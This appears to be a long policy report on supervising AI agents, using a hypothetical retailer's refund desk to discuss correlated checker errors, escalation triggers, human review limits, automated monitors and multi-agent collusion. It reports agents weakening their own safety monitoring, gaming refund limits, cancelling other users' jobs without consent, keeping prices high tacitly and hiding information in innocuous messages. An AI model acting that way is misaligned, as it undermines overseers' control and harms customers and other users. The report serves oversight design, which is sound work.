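Suppose the refunds agent gets 2% of cases wrong, or 200 in every 10,000. If the checker misses 10% of those errors, 20 wrong refunds get through, or 0.2% of all cases. If both agents run on the same model and the checker misses 80% of the errors, 160 get through, or 1.6%, and the retailer would be paying for a second agent that removes only a fifth of the errors.

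These miss rates are invented, but measurements suggest that the bad case is realistic. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, use a standard formula for how often two models are wrong together:

both wrong = p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂))

Here p₁ and p₂ are the two error rates, and ρ is the correlation between the errors, which is zero if they are independent. If the refunds agent errs on 2% of cases and the checker would err on 10%, both err on 0.2% of cases when their errors are independent. With a correlation of 0.25, that share rises to 1.25%, so 125 of the 200 errors get through. A correlation of one third gives the 1.6% in the bad case.

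Gorbett and colleagues tested 15 openly available models and found an average correlation of about 0.25 between the errors in their text answers. In some tests, up to 37% of the claims that two models both accepted were false. Each true claim was paired with a false one, so this share would be lower where errors are rare. The models judged simple facts, such as which of two numbers is larger, so the correlation could be higher or lower for refunds.

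Buying the checker from another supplier helped little. On one measure, pairing models from different families lowered the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26, but the rate at which both were wrong fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. On another measure, that rate rose slightly, from 8.4% to 8.9%. Both measures were based on the models' internal activity rather than their written answers. Differences in accuracy can outweigh the gain from diversity, so an accurate checker from the same family may beat a weaker one from another family. Very closely related models are still a poor choice. Kim and colleagues found two related models that gave the same wrong answer 97% of the time when both were wrong.

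Giving the checker better information can help more. Mohammadi built a simulated refund desk and planted faults in correct runs, such as a refund paid without the eligibility check. Many of these faults left the reply to the customer unchanged, so a checker that read only the request and the reply could not detect them. When the same model saw every step and was instructed to check each one, it caught all 200 of these faults and raised no false alarms on 100 correct runs.

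The study also shows how a firm could overstate a checker's ability by reporting only its catch rate. The reply-only checker flagged 34% to 76% of the faults it could not see, depending on the type of fault, but it flagged the matching correct runs just as often. A supervisor should therefore ask for both the catch rate and the false-alarm rate, measured on paired cases that differ only in the planted fault.

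Fixed rules complement a model because the two fail for different reasons. Mohammadi's rules caught every fault in four of the six types. They missed runs in which the agent looked up the order again instead of reading the refund policy, but the step-by-step checker caught those. Neither reliably caught invented promises in the agent's replies. The retailer could use both, have the checker read the order records instead of the first agent's summary, and prevent either agent from releasing a payment that the rule layer has blocked.

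### What fixed rules miss

Some requirements cannot be written as code. Hong and colleagues examined 126 requirements for airline, in-car and medical assistants and judged that software could enforce 74% of them, mostly with simple checks. A language model had written the medical requirements, so the share in real companies may differ. The rest concerned tone, invented information, the order of a conversation and common sense. *What Can Be Enforced?* (2026) gives the example of a rule against sending personal information, where compliance depends on meaning and any judge of meaning can make mistakes.

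A firm can often replace a vague rule with a narrower one, but the narrower rule misses some cases the original covers. Hong and colleagues discuss an airline rule against offering compensation unless the customer explicitly asks for it. Software could block compensation until the customer's reply is exactly the word "compensation". This check would be easy to enforce, but it would turn away a customer who wrote "I want my money back".

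Fairness is harder still, because a single refund seldom shows whether the retailer treats people fairly. The rule layer can require the same evidence from everyone, and the retailer can compare refund rates across customer groups each month. A person has to judge the unusual cases. Fixed rules are still useful because they spare that person the routine cases, but passing them is not evidence that a decision is fair.

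Agents can also follow a rule while defeating its purpose. When Stettler and colleagues had a simulated customer demand a $1,200 refund, agents with no software limit on refunds paid one in 54 of 60 trials. With a $500 ceiling, no refund exceeded the limit, but in nine trials the agent paid $500 that nobody had asked for, when it should have paid nothing and passed the case to a person.

Better rules can close some of these gaps. Line 5 of the retailer's list counts earlier refunds on the same order because an agent could otherwise split a £240 refund into three payments of £80. To prevent unwanted partial refunds, Stettler and colleagues suggest requiring a record that the customer accepted the amount or that a manager authorised it. But each fix makes the list longer, and a long list is more likely to block honest claims.

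The retailer can look for unforeseen gaps in its rules by checking decisions near its limits. If refunds between £95 and £100 rise from 2% of the total to 15% after the £100 limit takes effect, the agent may be trimming larger claims to avoid escalation. The rule layer would have allowed all of those refunds, so someone has to look at the pattern and read a sample of the cases.

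## Deciding when an agent must stop and ask a person

When a customer claims £240 for a broken chandelier, the retailer's rule layer holds the refund and passes the case to an employee. The rule alone doesn't settle questions such as what the employee sees, how long they have, and what happens to the refund if they have already gone home. A supervisor who asks only whether a person reviews large refunds will learn very little, because the retailer could truthfully answer yes even if its procedure was useless.

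### The parts of an escalation

A trigger is the condition that makes the software escalate. In the chandelier case, the trigger is a refund above £100. The employee should know which trigger applied, since a large claim needs a different check from a claim with no photograph.

The software then pauses the refund, and it should also hold the whole order so that no agent can act on it until the employee decides. If only the payment is paused, the stock agent might send a replacement chandelier, and the customer could end up with both the replacement and the refund. The refunds agent might also try another route, such as a £95 voucher.

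The employee needs to see the photograph, the order record and the customer's earlier claims as well as the agent's summary, because an agent that has opened the wrong order can still write a sensible summary of it. The screen should also state exactly what approval will do, such as pay £240 to the customer's card and close the complaint.

The decision to ask a person depends on how long the case can wait and how many minutes the employee can spend on it. A day's delay does little harm to a chandelier claim, but an agent that blocks stolen payment cards can't wait until Monday. The time the employee can spend on each case depends on the length of the queue.

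If nobody answers in time, the software applies a default. For a refund, it should keep holding the money and pass the case to a second person. Paying automatically would encourage fraudsters to claim late on a Friday, when staff are less likely to answer, while refusing automatically would deny honest customers their refunds because the retailer was short-staffed. If a card looks stolen, the software should block it, because unblocking a card is easier than recovering stolen money. An inspector can test the default by submitting a claim and making sure nobody answers it.

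The employee also needs the power to change the outcome. The Financial Stability Board, the international body that coordinates national financial authorities, describes effective oversight as giving people enough "ability, authority, and incentive to intervene" in its June 2026 draft, *Sound Practices for Responsible Adoption of Artificial Intelligence (AI)*. At the retailer, authority would include changing the amount and cancelling the replacement. An employee who sees a tenth identical fake claim within an hour should also be able to halt that type of refund while the others continue.

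Incentives are easier to get wrong. If the retailer judges its reviewers by cases per hour, and a refusal takes longer to write up than an approval, reviewers will learn to approve. The draft suggests measuring the quality of their decisions instead.

### Choosing the triggers

A trigger based on money is the simplest to build, but it misses some of the worst things an agent can do.

| Trigger | Example at the retailer | Main weakness |
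|---|---|---|
| Money | A refund above £100 | Misses harmful actions that cost nothing |
| Irreversibility | Deleting a customer's account | Someone must classify each action correctly |
| Uncertainty | Repeated runs give different answers | Misses errors the agent makes consistently |
| Novelty | A first order from a new supplier | Flags many harmless changes |
| People affected | Rewriting the returns page | Indirect effects are hard to count |

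DIGIT's *12 Steps to Safer AI Adoption in Financial Services* (2026), a news report on the Financial Stability Board's work, describes tests at a large life insurer. Testers could manipulate agents into trying to access unauthorised systems, and one agent tried to delete data files. A spending limit would not have flagged the deletion, because deleting a file is free.

Irreversibility is the best guide to whether a person must approve an action beforehand or can check it later. An action can become irreversible over time. The retailer can cancel an order for lamps until the supplier ships them, so holding each order for two hours before sending it would leave time to catch a mistake without requiring anyone to approve every order. Such a delay has little downside, and firms could use it more widely.

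The draft gives a low confidence score as an example of when a person might step in, but if the score comes from the model that made the mistake, it may be high even when the answer is wrong. The retailer could run each case several times and escalate if the answers differ. This costs more and still misses any error the model makes every time.

Software outside the agent can detect new kinds of action by comparing each proposed action with a record of past ones. The record needs to end at a fixed date, because if the retailer updates it every night, an agent that changes gradually will never do anything that looks new.

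The number of people affected matters most for actions that set terms for everyone. For example, shortening the returns period costs the retailer nothing but could deprive thousands of customers of a refund. The severity of the harm matters too, since rejecting one job applicant may do more harm than sending a hundred people the wrong lampshade.

Using all five triggers at once could overwhelm the reviewers. If each independently flagged 3% of actions, together they would flag about 14%. Real triggers overlap, so the total would be lower, but it could still be more than the reviewers can handle. One reasonable arrangement is to require approval for actions that are costly, are irreversible or affect many people, and to use uncertainty and novelty to decide which cases the reviewers read first.

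### The Financial Stability Board's guidance

The Financial Stability Board published its final guidance for financial firms on 15 October 2026. According to Reuters' *Global financial watchdog calls for more human oversight of agentic AI* (2026), the guidance recommends that firms set clear, risk-based triggers for when an agent must seek human approval, and that they oversee higher-risk uses more closely. DIGIT describes the guidance's 12 practices as voluntary and adaptable to a firm's size and risks.

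The Financial Stability Board's June draft already included approval at checkpoints among the steps that firms take, for high-risk actions and for those outside an agent's original scope. For financial transactions, it mentioned human approval or dual authorisation above a certain value, and restrictions on agents' direct access to payment systems. It also suggested investigating reviewers who approve everything. But these measures appeared in a long list of options, and the final version in October puts more weight on approval triggers. The board attributed this change to feedback on the draft, growing interest in agents among financial firms, and the distinct risks and controls that agents involve.

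The board also removed the draft's suggestion that, as agents spread through a firm, it should adapt its human resources controls "in a way that treats them as synthetic employees". The final guidance instead warns that agents "do not reason like humans" and may interpret their goals in unexpected ways, Reuters reported.

The change is an improvement, particularly for escalation. A new employee who is told to reduce refund costs will probably realise that this doesn't mean rejecting genuine claims, and may ask if unsure. A firm cannot count on an agent to do either, so the trigger for escalation must not depend on the agent's judgement about when to ask. An employee's good record also gives some indication of how they will work next year, but an agent may be running on a different model by then. Firms can still borrow some practices from personnel management, such as giving newcomers little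 authority at first.

The Global Financial Markets Association (GFMA, 2026), which represents large financial firms in Europe, Asia and North America, had asked the board to remove the phrase. In its July response, it argued that firms should focus instead on accountability, traceability and risk-based oversight. It also objected more broadly to prescription, and wanted the board to avoid wording that could imply a need for human oversight of every use and to present its case studies as illustrations. For low-risk uses, it argued, automated controls, alerts and independent testing could be more sustainable than manual checks that add nothing. It also wanted each firm to decide for itself how to assess which uses are material.

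The American Bankers Association welcomed the draft's proportionate approach and its focus on outcomes. *Sound Practices for Responsible Adoption of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), from the Bank Policy Institute and the Institute of International Bankers, called for more consistent rules across countries.

GFMA's best argument is that supervisors should judge oversight by whether it works in practice, not by whether a review step formally exists. But a supervisor can do that only if firms record how many harmful actions their reviewers catch, how often reviewers overrule an agent, and how long reviews take. Requiring these records would itself be fairly prescriptive. And if every bank defines a material use differently, the results will be hard to compare. A supervisor could let each firm set its own thresholds but require it to document and justify them and report the results in a common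 form.

The final guidance allows this because it remains non-binding, but it may not stay purely optional. The board prepared the report for the G20's finance ministers and central bank governors, and The Asian Banker's *Financial Stability Board points banks towards AI monitoring AI* suggests that the guidance's real status may depend on how national regulators treat it.

### What Article 14 of the AI Act requires

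Article 14 of the EU AI Act is binding, but it covers only high-risk systems. It requires providers to design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively during use. The oversight measures must suit the risks, the system's autonomy and the context, and the provider can either build them into the system or specify them for the deployer to carry out. Article 14 starts to apply in December 2027 for uses listed in the Act, such as hiring.

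As appropriate and proportionate, the people in charge must be able to:

- understand the system's abilities and limits, and notice when it malfunctions;
- stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a system's output;
- interpret the output correctly;
- decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output;
- interrupt the system with a stop button or similar procedure, so that it halts in a safe state.

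None of this requires a person to approve each action. Article 14 sets a fixed approval step only for systems that identify people remotely from biometric data, such as their faces. At least two competent people must separately confirm such an identification before anyone acts on it, although EU or national law can waive this for some police, migration, border and asylum work.

For the retailer's hiring agent, Article 14 describes what a person must be able to do but sets no trigger, time limit or default. That flexibility is sensible in a law that covers everything from exam marking to border control, but it also means that a retailer could install a stop button without specifying when anyone should press it. The word "effectively" gives a supervisor grounds to object, but the supervisor would need evidence of how the oversight works in practice.

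Agents also make some of these powers harder to use. Suppose the hiring agent is halfway through sending 400 rejection emails when an employee notices that the ranking is wrong. The employee can reverse the ranking but can't unsend the 200 emails already sent. It's also unclear which state is safe, since some applicants have heard and others haven't. A trigger that stopped the agent before the first email would have avoided both problems.

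### When there are more cases than people can read

Suppose the retailer's agents now take 20,000 actions a day. The triggers flag 3% of them, and each review takes five minutes. Twenty of the day's actions are harmful, and the triggers catch 18.

| | Today | Five times the volume |
|---|---|---|
| Actions a day | 20,000 | 100,000 |
| Flagged actions (3%) | 600 | 3,000 |
| Review time at five minutes each | 50 hours | 250 hours |
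| Harmful actions | 20 | 100 |
| Harmful actions flagged | 18 | 90 |

The triggers catch 90% of the harmful actions, but 582 of the 600 actions they flag are harmless. An employee who approved every flagged action without reading it would therefore be right 97% of the time.

If each employee can do six hours of careful review a day, the retailer needs nine reviewers now and 42 at five times the volume. If it keeps the same 50 hours of review at the higher volume, reviewers can spend one minute on each of the 3,000 cases or five minutes on each of 600. If they chose the 600 at random, they would see about 18 of the 90 flagged harmful actions, and the default would decide the other 2,400 cases, four-fifths of those flagged. A default of permitting the actions would let through about 72 harmful ones, in addition to the ten that the triggers missed, while a default of refusing them would block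 about 2,328 harmless ones.

These figures hold only if reviewers recognise every harmful action, which experiments give good reason to doubt. In *Rare items often missed in visual searches*, Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005) asked volunteers to look for tools in cluttered pictures. The volunteers missed 7% of the tools when half the pictures contained one, 16% when 10% did, and 30% when 1% did. The retailer's 3% lies between 1% and 10%. If its reviewers missed harmful actions at similar rates, they would let through three to five of the 18 that the triggers caught each day.

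Reading a refund claim differs from searching a picture, and part of the effect may come from haste. In *Rare Targets Are Rarely Missed in Correctable Search* (2007), Fleck and Mitroff let volunteers correct their previous answer, and most of the extra misses disappeared. In later experiments with harder, baggage-like pictures, many of the extra misses remained. A button that gives reviewers a few minutes to undo their last approval would be cheap and might help, but the retailer shouldn't expect it to solve the problem.

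A recommendation from a machine can also mislead experts. In *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Dratsch, Chen and colleagues (2023) had 27 radiologists classify mammograms using suggestions, some deliberately wrong, that supposedly came from an AI system. The most experienced radiologists classified 82% of cases correctly when the suggestion was right and 46% when it was wrong. For the least experienced, accuracy fell from 80% to 20%. This is a reason to have reviewers look at the evidence and form a view before they see what the agent recommends.

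People also pay less attention to what a machine doesn't flag. In *Does automation bias decision-making?* (1999), Skitka, Mosier and Burdick had volunteers monitor a simulated cockpit. Those without an automated aid responded to 97% of the events that mattered, while those with one responded to only 59% of the events it failed to flag. The retailer's employees might assume that any unflagged action is safe.

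Frequent false alarms may make matters worse. *Overriding of Drug Safety Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry* (van der Sijs, Aarts and colleagues, 2006) reviewed studies of hospital software and found that clinicians overrode between 49% and 96% of alerts. Many of those overrides were probably correct, because many alerts were irrelevant. For the same reason, a high approval rate at the retailer would not prove that reviewers are careless.

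Human review helps in some conditions. *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined 106 experiments and found that, on average, people working with AI did worse than whichever of the two was better alone. The combination did better, however, when people outperformed the AI on their own. A reviewer is therefore most useful when they know something the agent doesn't, such as when they can telephone the customer. A reviewer who sees only the same text as a more accurate agent may make its decisions worse.

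The retailer can measure how well its reviewers catch errors by planting test cases with known faults among the real ones. Airport security services do this by inserting images of fake weapons into the X-rays of real bags. If reviewers approve eight of 20 planted bad refunds, the retailer knows that the review step is weak. A second approver helps less if both people see each other's decisions, since each may leave the checking to the other, as agents in teams do.

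One of the Financial Stability Board's case studies shows why records should include review time. An insurer's underwriters receive about 4,000 requests a month for preliminary assessments. AI now drafts each assessment for them to review, and turnaround has fallen from between one and three business days to about 45 seconds. If that figure includes the review, the underwriters can hardly be reading the drafts; otherwise, it leaves out the step that protects the customer. At five minutes each, 4,000 reviews would take about 333 hours a month.

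### Loosening review in stages

A firm can start by having a person approve every decision, then relax the review as evidence accumulates. Utah is trying this in a state-approved pilot that began in October 2026 and lets an AI system from the company Nolla Health issue new acne prescriptions without a doctor's visit. As Becker's Hospital Review (2026) reported in *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions*, the system can choose only from a short list of treatments that patients apply to the skin. A physician approves every prescription for the first 100 patients, reviews decisions after they are made for patients 101 to 500, and then checks a weekly sample.

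Much of the safety here comes from the short list, which limits the harm any one mistake can do. The numbers of patients are weaker evidence of safety than they appear. If the system made a serious error for 3% of patients, there would still be about a 5% chance of seeing none in the first 100. If it made one for every 1,000 patients, there would be a 90% chance of seeing none in the first 100 and a 61% chance of seeing none in the first 500. To show with 95% confidence that the rate is below one in 1,000, the physician would have to review about 3,000 patients without finding a serious error. A lower standard may be acceptable for acne creams, but it would not be for blood thinners.

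A supervisor should therefore base each step on evidence as well as a count. Before the physician stops approving prescriptions in advance, the results should show that the physician rarely had to make an important correction. The physician's agreement with the system is weak evidence, since doctors may follow a wrong suggestion, as the radiologists did. For some patients, the physician could choose a treatment before seeing the system's choice, and the pilot could compare the two. Reviewing prescriptions afterwards also makes sense only if someone can reach the patient before a mistake does lasting harm, which is usually realistic with an acne cream.

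Moving to weekly samples requires different evidence, because some side effects appear only after weeks of use. The supervisor should look at patients' outcomes after follow-up and compare them by age and skin tone, since a good average can hide a poor result for one group. Sample size also matters, because if the system issues 200 prescriptions in a week and the physician checks 20 at random, the physician has a 90% chance of missing a single dangerous one.

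The system should also return to an earlier stage after a new model, a longer list of drugs or an error serious enough to report to the authorities. The Financial Stability Board's draft describes a similar approach, in which financial firms would set triggers for moving between forms of oversight based on performance or users' requests. The retailer could do the same with its refunds agent, having a person approve every refund again after each change of model.

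### Automated monitoring

Even with staged review, people cannot follow everything that many agents do. The draft accepts that real-time human monitoring becomes impractical as firms use more agents, because one agent can take hundreds of intermediate steps and make a mistake in any of them. It suggests that other AI systems may have to do some of the monitoring and alert people when necessary, although the firm and its staff remain accountable. The Asian Banker reports that some securities regulators are also experimenting with AI that assesses other AI systems.

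GFMA also supports continuous monitoring, arguing that approval before launch cannot govern a system whose capabilities may change afterwards. This is a useful concession from an industry that generally wants fewer prescribed controls.

Suppose a monitoring model reads the retailer's 600 daily flagged cases first, clearing 80% of the harmless ones and passing on 95% of the harmful ones. People would then review about 134 cases instead of 600, which would take 11 hours instead of 50, and 13% of those cases would be harmful instead of 3%. At five times the volume, they would need 56 hours, close to what the retailer spends today. However, about one more harmful action would get through each day at today's volume, and four or five more at the higher volume.

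Like any agent that checks another, the monitor may miss the same problems as the first agent. If it escalates only 60% of the harmful cases, it will wrongly clear seven of the 18. The retailer could easily mistake the resulting shorter queues and fewer alarms for success.

Random checks of unflagged actions are worthwhile but slow. Two of the 19,400 unflagged actions each day are harmful, so an employee who read 200 unflagged actions at random each day would find a harmful one about every seven weeks. Planting faults is a much quicker way to measure what the triggers and the monitor miss, at least for the kinds of fault people think to plant.

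People can also review the rules that govern many actions instead of reviewing each action. The Asian Banker describes a large bank from the draft's case studies whose fraud systems monitor more than 80 million signals a day. An agent proposes new fraud detection rules, and the bank's analysts approve each one before it takes effect. The agent has helped to write or update three-quarters of the bank's card fraud rules. Partly thanks to the system, fraud losses in the first six months of the bank's 2026 financial year were more than a fifth lower than a year earlier. Those results don't show how much the analysts' approval contributed. The arrangement does let analysts influence many transactions with one decision, and it gives them time to test a rule on past data. A bad rule that they approve will also do more damage than a single bad action, so the bank still needs to monitor each rule's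 effects after approval.

Whatever mix of people and software a firm chooses, the agents must not be able to change it. In October 2026, OpenAI disclosed that some of its agents had weakened their own safety monitoring, ABC News reported. This is a strong reason to keep triggers and monitors out of agents' reach. At the retailer, the triggers belong in the rule layer, and no agent should have permission to edit them, pause the monitor or delete its records. The payment service can also require a regular signal from the monitor and stop accepting refunds when the signal stops. Switching off the monitor would then stop refunds, which would soon give an employee a reason to investigate.

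## Rules for agents that belong to different organisations

The retailer can stop its own agents from pausing a monitor, but it has no such control over the shopping agent that a customer sends to its website. Meta launched a personal agent called Muse in the UK on 24 November 2026, and the Competition and Markets Authority (CMA, 2026) expects similar products in the coming months. When a customer's agent asks for a refund, part of the system that decides the outcome belongs to someone else, and the retailer can't test or supervise that part.

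### Three settings

Reid and colleagues sort multi-agent systems into three types by the minimum governance that any two agents share. In the first, one organisation controls every agent. In the second, several organisations send agents into a venue such as a marketplace and accept its rules. In the third, agents meet on the public internet, where nobody has authority over all of them. The tools for governing agents become weaker with each type.

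| Lever | One owner | Several owners, shared rules | Open environment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access | The firm sets it for every agent | Each firm limits its own agents; the venue decides who enters | Each firm limits its own agents |
| Decision rules | The firm | Each firm, plus conduct the venue forbids | Each firm, for its own agents |
| Human approval | The firm | Each firm; the venue can delay deals to allow time for it | Each firm, if the other side will wait |
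| Testing | The firm tests the whole system | The venue organises joint tests | Each firm tests against simulated strangers |
| Emergency halt | The firm | The venue | Nobody can halt everything |

A supervisor would deal with the firm in the first setting and mainly with the venue's operator in the second, because every participant there must follow the same conditions. The third setting has no operator, so the supervisor has to work through individual firms and the services that most agents need, such as payment networks.

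Reid and colleagues point out that a firm moves between these settings by choosing where to deploy its agents, not by buying better ones. A firm can also move by accident. The retailer built its refund desk for human customers, but when a customer connects an agent, the desk becomes part of a system with two owners. The retailer may not know this has happened, because nothing forces the customer's agent to identify itself.

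### What happens when every user has an agent

Groups of agents can do badly even when their owners are not in dispute. In *Worse Together*, Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen (2026) compared a single agent that served every user with a team that had a separate agent for each user. They tested five recent models on 77 scenarios, usually running each arrangement 20 times per scenario. The scarce resource in each scenario was a computing budget, a clinic's calendar, a shared order or booking, or time to merge software changes before a release. The users had different goals, but there was room for compromise.

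The table gives results for two of Anthropic's models as a percentage of the best achievable outcome. The separate agents could message one another.

| Task | Opus 5, one agent for all | Opus 5, one agent each | Sonnet 5, one agent for all | Sonnet 5, one agent each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computing budget | 64% | 30% | 32% | 12% |
| Software release | 92% | 81% | 93% | 78% |
| Clinic | 84% | 71% | 74% | 65% |

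In the fourth task, assistants arranged a group meal or trip, and the single agent honoured a particular user's request about twice as often as the team did.

Much of the trouble with the computing budget came from inactive agents. As teams grew from four agents to sixteen, the share of Sonnet 5 agents that ever did anything fell from 66% to 10%. Agents running on OpenAI's GPT models and Alibaba's Qwen instead cancelled or shrank other users' jobs without consent about four to seven times per run, while Opus 5 agents never did. Runs with such interference usually scored higher than runs of the same scenario without it, so a supervisor who looked only at total output would favour the agents that interfere with other users' jobs.

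For group bookings, agents often paid before reading their messages. In at least 94% of the team runs that ended in a booking, the agent that made the booking had been sent the user's request. But the request was in that agent's input when it paid in only 47% to 67% of runs, depending on the model.

Paliskara and colleagues reran failed cases with a platform check that blocked payment until the paying agent had read all its pending messages. With the check, 73% of Opus 5 runs honoured the request, compared with 46% in a plain rerun. For Sonnet 5, the figures were 62% and 30%. Letting only one lead agent pay made almost no difference. A marketplace could apply the message check to every agent without seeing any agent's model or instructions.

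The best remedy for the computing budget would be harder to copy, because it added a lead agent to direct the others and competing firms are unlikely to accept one. They also would not give all their plans to a single agent, even though one did so well in the comparison. The gap between the single agent and the teams is therefore better read as a drawback of separate ownership than as a reason to end it. Even that may overstate the drawback, because in the clinic better instructions alone raised the Opus 5 team from 71% to 95%, above the single agent's 84%. The scenarios were also simulated, and Claude models judged whether agents had consented, with no check against human judgement.

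### When the owners want different things

Agents that belong to competitors can also benefit their owners while harming everyone else. Reid and colleagues describe agents that exaggerate their need for a shared resource, or that build up trust over many small deals and then break a large one. They also cite simulations of a shared fishery, a shared pasture and a pollution problem, in which language models with neutral instructions usually exhausted the resource quickly, although a sustainable strategy was available. Restraint by one firm does little good in such cases because the others take what it leaves.

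Agents can cause harm by all doing the same thing at once. Suppose 8,000 shopping agents track the price of a lamp, and a retailer cuts that price by £1. All 8,000 place an order, the retailer raises its price in response, and the agents all move to the next shop, which also raises its price. Reid and colleagues expect this kind of cycle in markets such as insurance and energy, where sellers offer much the same thing.

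Testing agents individually can miss differences in how they perform as a group. In *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity* (2026), groups of nine agents chose between services that could complete at most eight of their requests. The researchers gave the agents random numbers, either one number for a whole group or a different one for each member. With two of the models, groups whose members had different numbers completed markedly more requests. The full set of numbers was the same in both conditions and the agents chose each service about equally often, so tests of individual agents would have found almost no difference. A venue could apply the same method by giving agents different waiting times or showing them offers in different orders.

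### Pricing agents that never make an agreement

Agents can also produce high prices, which benefit the firms that use them. Suppose the retailer and one rival sell the same lamp to a total of 100 customers a day, and each lamp costs them £40. If both charge £60, they split the customers and each makes £1,000 profit a day. If the retailer's pricing agent cuts its price to £58, the retailer wins every customer and makes £1,800 a day until the rival responds. Then both drop to £45 and each makes £250 a day.

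If the rival takes a day to respond and the low prices last a day, the retailer gains £800 and loses £750, so the cut is barely worth making. If the rival's agent responds within an hour, the retailer gains £33 and still loses £750. Two agents that watch each other and learn from results can therefore settle near £60 without being told to and without exchanging anything except public prices.

In 2020 Calvano and colleagues showed that learning programs far simpler than language models could keep prices high in a simulated market by punishing a rival that cut its prices. Reid and colleagues cite some evidence from real markets as well. A 2024 study of German petrol stations by Assad and colleagues found that after stations adopted pricing software, margins rose by roughly 36% in markets with two or three competitors.

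CMA's *AI and collusion* (2026) summarises a later paper, published in 2025 by Fish and colleagues, in which language-model agents in simulated markets also reached prices above the competitive level, and the wording of their instructions affected the result. Work by Keppo and colleagues from 2026 finds that having more agents, and more varied ones, can reduce the risk. Real markets often have more than two sellers, but their agents may be less varied than the number of sellers suggests if most sellers rent models from the same few developers. The CMA says there is no consensus yet. That seems right, because the mechanism is plausible and has appeared repeatedly in simulations, but nobody has shown how common it is among agents now in use.

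Competition law clearly prohibits some uses of pricing software. In a 2016 case, two online poster sellers had agreed not to undercut each other and used software to carry this out. Rivals may also break the law by passing confidential information through a shared tool. According to TLT's *CMA focus on AI, collusion and competition law*, the CMA opened an investigation in March 2026 into whether Hilton, IHG and Marriott did this through a pricing tool run by CoStar, which is also under investigation.

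The UK's Competition Act 1998 prohibits agreements between firms and "concerted practices", a looser kind of coordination. The two lamp agents have done neither. The law focuses on agreement because every shop has to be free to look at its rivals' prices, and a ban on matching them would also cover price cuts. This has worked tolerably well because people usually find it hard to keep prices high without talking to each other. If software can do it by watching prices, an investigator can no longer infer much from a lack of communication. Agents might also communicate in ways that investigators miss. The CMA cites an experiment by Motwani and colleagues in which agents that had been told not to share sensitive information learned to hide it in a message about the weather.

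On 30 October 2026 the CMA and the UK's financial, data protection and communications regulators published a joint statement on agents through the Digital Regulation Cooperation Forum (DRCF). DRCF's *Protecting people and businesses in an agentic economy* (2026) explains how existing law applies to personal agents and how the four authorities will work together. The CMA reports that the forum wrote to ministers on 16 November about developing such agents responsibly. In its detailed advice on collusion from March, the CMA tells firms to keep rivals' confidential information out of their pricing, test how their agents respond to different wording, and consider explicitly instructing the agents not to collude. Firms can now seek leniency for exchanging sensitive information through a shared algorithm, and informants can earn up to £250,000.

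The CMA's *Complying with consumer law when using AI agents* (2026) adds that a business is responsible if its agent does something illegal. The business therefore can't blame the agent, but this doesn't make it illegal for two agents to arrive at £60 independently. Telling an agent not to collude may not help much either, since an agent that learns from results doesn't have to produce anything that looks like collusion.

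The CMA can get round this problem with a market investigation, which lets it order remedies for weak competition without showing that the firms reached any understanding. This suits pricing agents better because the CMA looks at results. But market investigations are slow, with a normal time limit of 18 months, and they don't punish past conduct, so firms could keep what they earned in the meantime. Osborne Clarke's *CMA trains crosshairs on pricing algorithms and AI agents in the UK* (2026) reports that the authority could gain the power to request demonstrations of algorithms. The CMA could then run the retailer's agent against copies of its rivals' agents in a simulated market. The testers would set the costs, so they would know the competitive price and could see whether the agents stayed above it.

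### What a marketplace can require

Suppose the retailer's purchasing agent buys lamps in an online marketplace where each supplier has a sales agent. The marketplace operator can first set conditions for admission, requiring each agent's owner to accept rules of conduct, take part in joint tests, report incidents and agree to a procedure for disputes. A supervisor could set minimum conditions for every large marketplace, which would be far less work than inspecting thousands of sellers.

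A supplier has little reason to rely on the keys and registry that the retailer uses to identify its own agents unless both companies trust whoever vouches for them. In a marketplace, the operator can check each owner once and issue a credential that ties the agent to that owner. Other agents can then verify the credential before dealing with the agent.

The open internet has no equivalent. Reid and colleagues say the technical standards are mature but there is no widely trusted issuer of credentials. They compare this gap to the one Let's Encrypt filled for websites by giving away the certificates that secure web connections. Cancelling a credential is also a problem, because without a central issuer there is no reliable way to notify everyone who might still accept it.

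The link to an owner matters because agents are easy to copy. On Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, security researchers traced more than 1.5 million agents to about 17,000 people, an average of nearly 90 each. If a marketplace ranked suppliers by the number of agents that recommended them, a supplier could raise its rank by creating agents to recommend it, so the operator should count the owners of those agents instead.

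Shared message formats prevent everyday mistakes. The purchasing agent might send an order with separate fields for product, quantity, price and delivery date, and the marketplace would reject it if any field was missing. The rules also have to define the words, because "delivery" could mean the day the lamps leave the factory or the day they arrive. Both agents would send back the same terms before the deal becomes binding.

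At that point the marketplace should also have each agent's authority checked again, as a firm would before its own agents act. Reid and colleagues give the example of a buyer who lowers an agent's limit from $20,000 to $10,000 during several days of negotiation. The agent checks its limit only at the start, so it closes the deal above the new limit. A waiting period before the deal became final would give the buyer a chance to cancel.

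Payment networks can apply similar rules across many shops. Mastercard's Agent Pay, launched in Australia in January 2026, lets the merchant and both parties' banks recognise when an agent has made a purchase for the cardholder. Visa and Stripe launched comparable services in the same period. A supervisor that already oversees payments could use these networks to reach a large share of the agents that buy things, including many that never enter a formal marketplace.

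### Platforms that favour themselves and agents that leave

An operator with this much power can use it against competitors. If the marketplace also sells lamps, it could make outside agents wait two seconds for each price while its own agent gets prices at once, or it could reject rivals on vague safety grounds. In a similar case, the European Commission fined Google €2.42 billion in 2017 for favouring its own shopping service in search results, and the EU's highest court upheld the decision in 2024.

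The CMA can impose conduct requirements on the largest platforms in the UK, and Greenberg Traurig's *AI and consumer markets* identifies this as one of the powers potentially relevant to agents. A requirement could oblige the operator to publish its admission tests, put its own agents through them and give reasons for each rejection. An inspector could easily check whether the operator's own agents get faster responses by sending identical requests from one of them and from an outside agent. Subtler favouritism in ranking would be harder to prove.

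Monitoring for collusion creates a related risk. Reid and colleagues want participants to share data from their agents with the marketplace, which would look for prices that rise together. But an operator that holds every seller's pricing plans could become a hub through which rivals coordinate. The data should therefore go to a separate monitoring team and to the supervisor, and should not reach the sellers or the operator's own shop.

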